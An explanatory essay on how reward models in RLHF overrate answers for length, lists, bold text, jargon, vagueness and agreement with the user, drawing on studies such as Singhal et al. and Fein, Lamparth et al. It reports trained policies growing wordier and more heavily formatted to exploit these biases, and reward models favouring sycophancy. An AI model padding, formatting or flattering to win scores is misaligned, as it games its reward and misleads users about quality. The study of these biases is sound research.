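# How length, formatting, confident tone and agreement inflate reward-model scores for mediocre answers

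## Reward scores, their upper tail, and what makes a feature spurious

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good the answer is. Companies that build chatbots use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. People compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices and can then score millions of answers that nobody has time to read. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, the policy is the language model that writes the answers.

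Extra length, bullet points, a confident tone and agreement with the user can each raise an answer's reward score without making the answer better. Training and selection both favour the highest-scoring answers, so the top of the score range matters far more than the middle. To determine how many of the answers at the top are excellent and how many are mediocre but have these features, we first need to define what a score is and what it means for a feature to raise one undeservedly.

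### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is preference data: pairs of answers to one prompt, each with a label for the answer that a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another language model. To get from labels to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in two steps. Every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, and the formula becomes

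P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If answers A and B have the same score, a judge should be equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, the judge should prefer A about 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73. That rises to about 88% for a two-point gap and 95% for a three-point gap.

The reward model is usually an ordinary language model with one small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a number. For each training pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual label. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, commonly in a single pass through the data because further passes lead to overfitting.

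This procedure includes no direct measure of truth or usefulness. If judges preferred the longer answer in 60% of pairs, for whatever reason, length helps to predict the labels, and the score will partly reflect length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) attributes this problem to the standard training objective, which does not force a model to separate what makes answers good from what merely goes along with good answers.

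### Why scores only rank answers to the same prompt

The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Adding ten points only to the answers to one prompt also changes no prediction about a training pair, because both members of a pair answer the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that preference comparisons determine the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. A real reward model still returns a definite level of scores for each prompt, but the data give no reason to trust that level.

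An example in Lambert's book shows how comparing scores across prompts can mislead. Five prompts have four answers each. Selecting the best answer to each prompt includes one for prompt 5, which scores 0.6. Selecting the five highest scores overall includes two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5. If all the scores for prompt 5 were 0.4 higher, its best answer would score 1.0, the highest of all twenty, but the model's predictions for comparisons within each prompt would not change.

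*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows comparisons between answers to different prompts, which would help put their scores on a common scale. Ordinary preference data contain no such comparisons. A single score is also not a probability that the answer is correct; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that obtaining one requires a separate calibration step.

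So "upper tail" has to mean the highest-ranked answers to one prompt. If the policy writes 100 answers to a prompt, the top 1% is the highest-scoring answer and the top 10% is the ten highest-scoring answers, whatever their scores are.

### Two ways of using the scores

The simpler method is best-of-N. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. Lambert describes a related method, rejection sampling, in which developers then train the policy on the highest-scoring answers. They typically draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

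The other is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Here training shifts the policy towards answers with high scores, and a penalty keeps it from wandering too far from the model it started as. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers:

objective = average score − β × KL(new policy, starting model)

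The number β sets the price of moving away. For this objective the best possible policy has a neat form, which Lamparth and colleagues build on:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

If the starting model writes two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the ideal trained policy with β at 0.5 writes the higher-scoring answer exp(2), or about 7.4, times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. A constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt cancels out, as it does in the Bradley-Terry formula, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

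Best-of-N depends only on which answer ranks first, so a small undeserved increase in an answer's score does no harm if the order stays the same. KL-penalised training weights answers by the exponential of their reward, so the same increase can change the policy even when the ranking doesn't change, and two reward models that agree on every ranking can produce different policies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes RLHF as an exponential tilting of answer quality that can amplify errors where the learned reward and true quality diverge.

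### The definition

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives a simple example of such an error, in which length acts as a spurious feature. Changing the length of a solution to a mathematics problem may change its score substantially without making the solution any more or less correct.

Lamparth and colleagues give the term an exact meaning. Start with a list of measurable features of an answer, such as its length, how confident it sounds and how far it agrees with the user. A feature is spurious if, given the prompt and all the other features on the list, expected true quality does not depend on it. In symbols, with R for true quality, x for the prompt and φ for the features:

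E[R | x, all φⱼ except φᵢ] does not depend on φᵢ

We could test whether length is spurious by collecting many answers to one prompt and grouping those that match on every other listed feature. Length is spurious if the long and short answers within each group have the same average true quality, and the same holds for the other prompts.

This definition does not involve the reward model's score, so a feature can be spurious but harmless if it doesn't affect the score. Problems come from features that change the score without changing true quality.

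Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on which features are on the list. If the list omits correctness, length may look relevant simply because correct answers to hard questions tend to be longer. The choice of answers matters too, since two features that are correlated in one set may not be in another. Srivastava and colleagues give a parallel definition that aims to be more stable. They treat true reward as a function of the question and of causal attributes such as factuality and relevance, and assume that this relation would hold with other labellers or another answer generator, while correlations with spurious attributes might change.

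The comparison only makes sense if answers exist that differ in one feature and match on the rest, and Lamparth and colleagues admit that such answers often don't exist in ordinary language. A five-word answer, for example, has no room for twenty exclamation marks. Similarly, an answer can gain only so many headers and bullet points before it has to get longer.

### Correlation, effect, and features that are partly informative

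Cheerful answers can score higher on average than gloomy ones even if the score does not depend on tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the gloomy answers in a dataset also happen to have more typos and sloppier formatting. Comparing the average scores would then show a large "effect" of tone, even for a reward model that gives the same score to cheerful and gloomy versions of an otherwise identical answer.

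A counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one answer that differ only in a single attribute, would show directly how much that attribute changes the score. Real pairs are imperfect. Reber and colleagues had a language model rewrite film reviews to reverse their sentiment. One review had called a film the worst ever and given it a 2 instead of a 1, and the rewrite called it the best but kept the 2. Rewriting models also tend to fix typos. *RATE* therefore rewrites each answer, rewrites the result again, and compares the two rewrites, so that both versions have been through the same clean-up. This works if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the score.

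Removing an attribute from answers that have it can have a different average effect from adding it to answers that lack it. The average effect of removal is more useful for studying the upper tail, but it still includes many answers that score well below the top.

A feature's effect on the score is easy to confuse with its effect on true quality. *CoLD* (2025) separates the two for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution, by splitting the score into the effect of correctness with length held fixed and the effect of length with correctness held fixed. Rewriting answers and tracking the score measures only the effect on the score, so a separate check is needed to tell whether quality stayed the same.

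Length is the standard example of a partly informative feature. Lamparth and colleagues describe it as contributing something to quality directly, through completeness, while also carrying traces of hedging (wording that expresses uncertainty), flattery and wordiness. Their definition classes length as "structurally relevant" because quality depends on it somewhat, but they acknowledge that a two-way split is a rough summary of a spectrum.

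The rough split is too coarse for measuring inflation. If 100 extra words raise an answer's true quality by 0.2 points and its score by 0.5 points on the same scale, length is not spurious by the strict definition, but 0.3 points of the increase are unearned. Neutralising length should remove only that 0.3, because removing all 0.5 would penalise answers for being complete.

### Three cases that test the definition

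Suppose a short bread recipe leaves out preheating the oven, and a longer version includes it and scores higher. If completeness is on the list of features, length has not inflated the score, because the improvement comes from completeness. A test of length itself would compare the full recipe with a padded one that has the same steps and more words. If completeness is not on the list, length stands in for it and counts as relevant. In both cases the longer recipe deserves its higher score, at least up to the value of the missing step.

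Putting the recipe's steps in a numbered list instead of a paragraph leaves the content unchanged but makes the answer more useful, because a cook can find a step at a glance. Formatting is therefore part of quality for this prompt. A list adds nothing when the prompt asks whether a town lies north or south of a river. Because the definition conditions on the prompt, it can count formatting as spurious for the river question but not for the recipe, a difference that a single verdict across all prompts would hide. If true quality means correctness alone, however, the list is spurious for the recipe too.

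In the third case, a user writes that 17 is prime and asks for confirmation. Agreement cannot be varied here while correctness is held fixed, because every correct answer agrees with her. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the prompt and the other features fully determine a feature, their definition trivially classes it as spurious, so the classification is uninformative. A tester can avoid this problem by changing the prompt. The tester gives the reward model the same true statement after a user who believes it and after a user who denies it, and checks whether the true statement's lead in score over a false one shrinks in the second case. The test compares leads because raw scores are not comparable across prompts. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy or usefulness. But a reward model that favours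 agreement as such will look flawless as long as the users in its test set are right.

### Excellent, inflated and lucky answers

Noisy preference labels, like spurious features, can lead to undeserved scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula follows from assuming random logistic noise around the difference between two answers' underlying quality scores. Under that assumption, 27% of labels favor the lower-quality answer when the gap is one point. A reward model trained on a finite sample of such labels will misjudge some answers with no identifiable cause. These errors are random in the sense that a different sample of labels would have produced different ones, but a given trained model still gives the same answer the same score every time.

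A score can be written as the sum of true quality, unearned credit for a spurious feature, and random error. The figures below are invented and describe the four highest-scoring of thirty answers to one prompt, so the first three make up the top 10%.

| Answer | True quality | Unearned credit | Random error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
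| C | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| D | 2.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.4 |

A is excellent. Its score includes a little unearned credit, but it would stay in the upper tail without it. B is inflated, and if the unearned credit were removed from all thirty answers, it would fall to 1.5 and D would replace it in the top three. C is lucky, because it would stay in the upper tail if the feature were neutralised but drop out if random error were removed. D is the second-best of the four answers, but as scored it misses the top three.

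B and C look alike because both are mediocre answers with high scores, but they call for different remedies. A second reward model trained on fresh labels would probably not give C a high score again, but it may well do so for B if the new labels favor the same feature. Selecting for high scores tends to pick both kinds of answer, so counting every weak answer in the upper tail as inflated by length or flattery will overstate the effect of those features.

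### If raters like it, is it not quality?

One might object that calling a feature spurious only replaces the raters' taste with a researcher's. RLHF exists because nobody could write down what a good answer is. Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and there is no fact to look up, as there would be for the name of a president. On this view, if people prefer the version with the list, or the warmer one, then it is the better answer. Lambert has considerable sympathy for this objection. He regards style as bound up with the information it conveys, and points to Starling Beta, a 2024 model that climbed ten places in Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, with longer answers that he thinks did help readers.

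People can misjudge the quality of the answers they prefer. Lambert himself writes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to users who judge them quickly. A rater who picks a confident answer and then discovers that its central claim is false will usually want to change that choice. Lambert also recalls a note from Alibaba's Qwen developers, who found in 2023 that training directly on preferences improved their results with human judges but lowered them on benchmarks. This would be hard to explain if preference and quality were the same thing.

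What raters like also varies from rater to rater. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses with a shared rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers used interviews to trace the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks. The stability test of Srivastava and colleagues, which is to change the labellers and see what survives, would catch a quirk of one group but miss a shortcut that nearly every hurried reader takes.

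The most defensible standard for open-ended answers seems to be what raters would prefer after checking the content. It allows credit for a well-placed list or a kind tone, but not for a confident mistake. This standard is expensive to apply because few datasets record what raters thought after checking.

The choice of standard for true quality matters much more for some claims than for others. In mathematics and factual questions, true quality means correctness, so evidence that length or confident tone lifts wrong answers above right ones shows inflation under any standard except raters' first impressions. Claims about formatting depend most on the standard, because a higher score for a bulleted version of the same text is inflation if only correctness counts, but may be justified if readers find the list easier to use. Whether a higher score for flattery is inflation depends on whether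 users would still want the agreement once they knew it was unearned. Any estimate of the inflated share of the upper tail also depends on the standard and means little unless that standard is stated. Even if raters' first impressions are the standard, inflation can still be measured, because a reward model's score can rise with length or formatting by more than the raters' own choices would justify.

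## Length: when longer answers score higher, and when they no longer do

Length is the easiest of these features to measure. By 2023 several research groups had noticed that a model's answers grow longer during RLHF, but most attributed this to the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from RLHF would remain if answers stayed the same length.

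### How much of the early gains came from length

They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings, each with its own preference data. In WebGPT, people judged pairs of long answers to general questions. In Stack, the questions came from the technical forum Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counted as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and no humans labelled the pairs.

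To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word). They compared the average scores before and after training within each band, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. This estimates how much scores would have risen if lengths had not changed. In WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82, but the rise within bands was only 0.02, or 2% of the total. The share was 27% in RLCD and 53% in Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

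The 2% figure for WebGPT is not very reliable, because training lengthened the answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both before and after. Singhal and colleagues therefore also looked at training with a stronger KL penalty. With that penalty, the share of the gain not explained by length was 15% for WebGPT, 19% for RLCD and 57% for Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

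A longer answer may of course be a better one. To see how far length alone could go, they dropped the reward model and trained the policy on this formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of the target length earned a reward of 1, and an answer half as long earned 0.5. For 500 prompts per setting, a simulated panel of language-model judges then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement.

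| Setting | Average tokens before and after normal RLHF | Share of score gain within length bands | Win rate, normal RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward reproduced three quarters of the improvement in WebGPT and all of it in the other two settings. Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may have a length bias, but that can't be the whole explanation. When they drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, those answers won only 48% of comparisons in WebGPT and 52% in RLCD, even though they were longer than the answers from length-only training. The KL penalty may have made the difference, since without it the length-only win rate fell to 53% in WebGPT and 51% in RLCD. Repetitive padding is unlikely under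 the starting model, so a policy that is rewarded for length but penalized for unlikely text may write more descriptive answers instead.

This experiment shows that reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons were hardly more useful in training than a token counter, but it doesn't show that the longer answers were bad.

These reward models' scores also depended on length far more than the labels did. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 in WebGPT, 0.55 in Stack and 0.67 in RLCD, but always picking the longer answer would match only 56%, 60% and 63% of the labels. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs over several passes through the data. In most pairs, the reward models gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher,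 even in pairs where the label favoured the shorter one. Length seems to have been one of the few patterns simple enough to learn from such noisy data.

### What the extra words contain

These results leave open whether judges reward length itself or the information that comes with it. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) assume that the quality a judge perceives in an answer is the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which normally grows with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy, which does not rise when text is merely repeated.

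Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge rather than a reward model. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a language-model judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, here also GPT-4. Three copies of the same GPT-4 answer pasted together, which added length but no information, lost to the original more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, with about the same information mass as the originals. But when GPT-4 was asked for more detail, its answers won 65.8% of the time, and when it was asked for brevity, they won 16.0%. A panel of 25 people with expertise in language models produced similar win rates of 61.6% and 10.8%.

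More detail eventually stops helping. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the same instructions within set word limits. Against the standard answers, which average 364 words, answers under 200 words won 20.7% of the time. The win rate rose to 71.2% for answers of 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67.0% for answers of 800 to 1,000 words. They attribute the drop to very long answers becoming less consistent and therefore less desirable. That is plausible, but it means desirability depends on length in practice, so the two parts are less separate than the definition implies.

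They also gave the concise, original and detailed answers to ten reward models then in common use. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest. FsfairX, an openly available model built on Llama 3, gave averages of −1.40 for concise, 1.83 for original and 2.68 for detailed. Its average rose almost four times as much from concise to original as from original to detailed, and nine of the ten models had a larger increase in the first step than in the second. This is roughly what we would expect if the scores mostly reflected missing content. It isn't conclusive, because nobody measured how much of FsfairX's 0.85-point increase from original to detailed the extra detail deserved.

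### Estimating a win rate at equal length

Instead of asking for longer or shorter answers, researchers can leave the answers as they are and correct for length statistically. AlpacaEval's leaderboard needed such a correction, because developers could climb it by making their models wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to the judge's decisions:

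P(model beats baseline) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, which the Bradley-Terry formula also uses, turns any number into a probability. The model term measures how good the model is in general, and the instruction term measures how hard each instruction is for the baseline. The length term is a coefficient times a transformed difference in length between the two answers. The transformation makes the effect level off, so going from 100 to 200 extra words matters more than going from 1,100 to 1,200. After fitting the regression, setting the length term to zero gives the win rate the model would supposedly have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

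Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to 0.2 for some instruction, and the length term is 0.4. The predicted win rate is logistic(0.6), or about 65%. Without the length term it is logistic(0.2), or about 55%, so ten points of the apparent advantage comes from length.

The correction removes much of the reward for verbosity. Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence that this rise was more than chance is modest (p = 0.07). The corrected score can still be manipulated to some extent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions (2024)* reports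 that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers.

Hu and colleagues object that length-controlled win rates differ from human votes by as much as 24 points for concise answers. The comparison is odd because the voters judged answers of unequal length, while the corrected rate estimates what would happen at equal length.

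Their own experiment with matched lengths is a fairer check. People compared each answer with a GPT-4 answer from the same length band. Concise answers won 29.6% of those comparisons and detailed answers won 56.0%, close to the length-controlled estimates of 35.2% and 54.1%. Answers to a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic won 58.9%, so the estimate of 49.4% was clearly too low. The regression seems to have removed credit for their useful content along with credit for length.

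### Five reward models and a test with correct answers

Mathematics allows a cleaner test of length, because a solution can get longer without becoming more or less correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses this in its study of several biases in five openly available reward models. The oldest, OpenAssistant's 2023 model, is built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model than those behind chatbots. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training pipeline but start from different language models: Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (the number at the end of each name is the parameter count in billions). The fifth is AllenAI-Llama-8B, from the Allen Institute for AI. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better answer first, Skywork-Llama-8B led with 89.4% accuracy, while the DeBERTa model scored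 26.4%.

Fein and colleagues mostly use questions with known answers. They change one feature of an answer, keep its correctness fixed, and record how often the correct answer still outscores an incorrect one. To test length, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer with the same final answer, which raised its average length to 477 words.

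| Reward model | Correct concise answer beats incorrect | Correct verbose answer beats incorrect | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

When the correct and incorrect answers are similar in length, the DeBERTa model picks the correct one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. Its 83.7% accuracy when the correct answer is verbose comes from the extra words. The test includes no verbose incorrect answers, but a model that favours length regardless of correctness would presumably rank those highest just as often.

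The four newer models have the opposite bias and favor short answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores the incorrect answer higher in 19% of cases when the correct one is concise, and in 44% when the correct one is verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by the models' developers, who curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Brevity can therefore inflate a score enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

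The longer solutions may deserve part of the penalty. A reader would rather have a 171-word solution to a school problem than a 477-word one, and the rewriting model may have introduced clumsy or mistaken steps while keeping the final answer. But few readers would prefer a wrong answer to a wordy correct one, so the reversals are hard to defend unless the rewrites were often faulty.

### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

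A different measurement on the same five models seems to contradict this. Across all the answers in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and score is positive for every model, at 0.611 for DeBERTa, 0.465 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 0.369 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.296 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B. AllenAI-Llama-8B has the third-highest correlation even though it penalizes verbose mathematics the most.

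These figures pool answers to many different prompts, which can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any single prompt. Suppose one prompt is a question about the capital of France, and its answers are 10, 20 and 30 words long, with scores of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. Another is a question about how vaccines work, and its answers are 210, 220 and 230 words long, with scores of 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0. The correlation between length and score is 0.99 over all six answers but −1 within each prompt, so best-of-3 would pick the shortest answer both times.

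The pooled correlation is high only because the vaccine answers are both longer and higher-scoring than the answers about France. The overall level of scores for a prompt is arbitrary, so we could subtract 2 from every vaccine score. The pooled correlation would then drop from 0.99 to −0.08, but the shortest answer would still win for both prompts. Only the relation between length and score within a prompt affects which answer wins.

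Fein and colleagues also measured this, using 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K questions. They computed the correlation separately for each prompt and averaged the results.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.024 |
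| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | 0.030 |

On the AlpacaEval answers, the average absolute correlation between length and score is 0.316 when all answers are pooled, but about 0.10 when each answer is compared only with others to the same prompt. Roughly two thirds of the apparent dependence on length therefore disappears within prompts.

The newer models penalize verbose solutions even though their scores on GSM8K have almost no correlation with length. Two differences between the tests could explain this. Rewriting nearly tripled the length of a solution, which is probably much more than length normally varies among 64 attempts at a school problem. The correlations also don't hold correctness fixed, so a penalty on length could be offset if fuller solutions are more often right.

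### How much length still matters

Results from other reward models suggest that a model's age alone does not determine whether it favors longer answers. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) split the answer pairs in the original RewardBench by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. FsfairX ranked 95.1% of pairs correctly when the better answer was longer, but only 77.9% when it was shorter. The figures were 89.9% and 89.3% for GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, and 96.7% and 95.7% for the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so pooling answers to different prompts cannot explain FsfairX's 17-point gap. The pairs with a shorter better answer were probably not much harder either, since the other two models did about equally well on both groups.

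The within-prompt correlations give a rough estimate of how much longer than average the highest-scoring of 64 answers would be. Suppose that scores and lengths both follow a bell curve and that the lengths of answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 50 words. The top answer's score is then about 2.35 standard deviations above average, and its expected extra length is 2.35 × 50 words times the correlation. With the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found for WebGPT, the top answer would be about 85 words longer than average. With Skywork-Llama-8B's 0.134 it would be about 16 words longer, and with AllenAI-Llama-8B's −0.061 about 7 words shorter. The comparison is only rough because the correlations come from different prompts and policies. The average correlation could also be near zero because longer answers gain a lot on some prompts and lose as much on others.

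Length clearly still inflates the scores of some reward models, including the DeBERTa model and FsfairX. For the Skywork and AllenAI models, the average effect of length on scores in open-ended chat is weakly positive or slightly negative. Some of any positive effect may be deserved, because these correlations also reflect any value the extra words add. The better-documented problem with these four models is their penalty of 7.5 to 25 points on correct but verbose mathematics. The evidence for a change over time is thin, since it compares one old model with four new ones, three of which share a training pipeline. Less dependence on length also doesn't necessarily mean less inflation overall. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty during training shortened answers but made the policy overconfident.

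## Formatting, style and features nobody thought to check

Longer answers usually contain more lists, headings and bold text, so some of the increase in score that seems to come from length may come from formatting. Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because researchers can put a phrase in bold or split a paragraph into bullet points without changing a word.

### How formatting earns credit

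Reward models score formatted answers higher because those answers win more often in the preference data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference collection, which developers have used to train many openly available reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

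The Bradley-Terry formula turns these percentages into points. If a reward model had no information about two answers except which one had a list, it would minimize its loss by giving the list a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. The bonus for jargon would be about 0.18 points. A real reward model also has access to the content, which could account for some of those labels if it tends to be better in answers with lists, but a list is much easier to detect than a better explanation.

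Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how little data it takes to create such a preference. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and deleted the pairs that contained the format they were studying. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in that format, with the formatted answer labelled as better. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind. A model with no preference would score the formatted version higher about half the time.

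| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs, and they were enough to raise the figure for lists by 20 points. These pairs have an unusually strong effect, though, because only the format can explain their labels and no other pair left after the deletions contradicts them. In ordinary data some answers with lists lose, so 100 ordinary pairs would presumably have a smaller effect.

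Deleting every pair with bold text or lists is not a practical remedy. It removed 57% of the data, and the resulting reward model was 64.4% accurate on difficult chat comparisons, compared with 71.4% for a model trained on all the data. Zhang and colleagues also found that policies trained with their reward models used more bold text and lists than before, even when the reward model was trained on the cleaned data.

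They gave the same kind of test to seven existing preference models, with mixed results. FsfairX, the reward model with the 17-point length gap, scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs and the list version higher in 68.5%, but the emoji version higher in only 15%. Other researchers had retrained FsfairX to remove several known biases, which did not include formatting. In the retrained model, the figure for bold fell to 77.5%, but the figure for lists rose to 84%.

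### Five features compared with human judgement

A reward model's preference for lists may be justified if readers like them too. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared reward models' preferences with people's on five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones).

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o answer each one. As in the *RATE* method, they compared two rewrites, one in which GPT-4o exaggerated the feature and one in which it took the feature out again. For vagueness, the second rewrite went deeper into one point at roughly the same length, so length alone could not explain a preference for the vague version. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid annotators judged four of the features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness because the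 questions were about research on language processing.

They used two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature gets the higher score.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree about whether that version is better.

An ideal reward model would have zero miscalibration, and its skew would match the share of pairs in which people chose the exaggerated version. The table gives averages for four reward models trained on the Skywork data. The last two columns show, in percentage points, the effect of a retraining method I describe below.

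| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Change in skew after retraining | Change in miscalibration after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people | about 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 |

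The reward models scored the list version higher about as often as people chose it, so most of that credit is deserved if the standard is what readers prefer. For length and vagueness, however, the reward models favoured versions that people usually rejected. For jargon, they scored the plain version higher slightly more than half the time, but people chose it far more consistently.

Miscalibration has to be compared with the rate at which random choices would disagree with people. For jargon, miscalibration was above 50%. If the reward models had picked the jargon version in a random 47.5% of pairs, they would have disagreed with people in 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209, or about 49%, of cases, so their actual choices were no better than random. For structure, miscalibration was 12.6%, but random choices would have given only about 19%, because both people and reward models nearly always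 chose the list.

The human votes are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement on length, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. This implies that the three annotators were unanimous on only about one pair in six, while random votes between two answers would be unanimous on one in four. Annotators could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, but the majority vote on any single pair is still weak evidence of a preference about length. The totals are more reliable, and the gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is too large to be chance.

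To retrain the reward models, they took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. That answer was still labeled as rejected, so the new pairs associate the feature with losing. With 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The drop in miscalibration is statistically clear only for jargon and vagueness. For structure, estimated miscalibration rose, probably because the method teaches a reward model to score lists lower whether or not readers like them.

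### When style and correctness conflict

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, October 2024) tests whether formatting can make a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one. It covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "hard" ones, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

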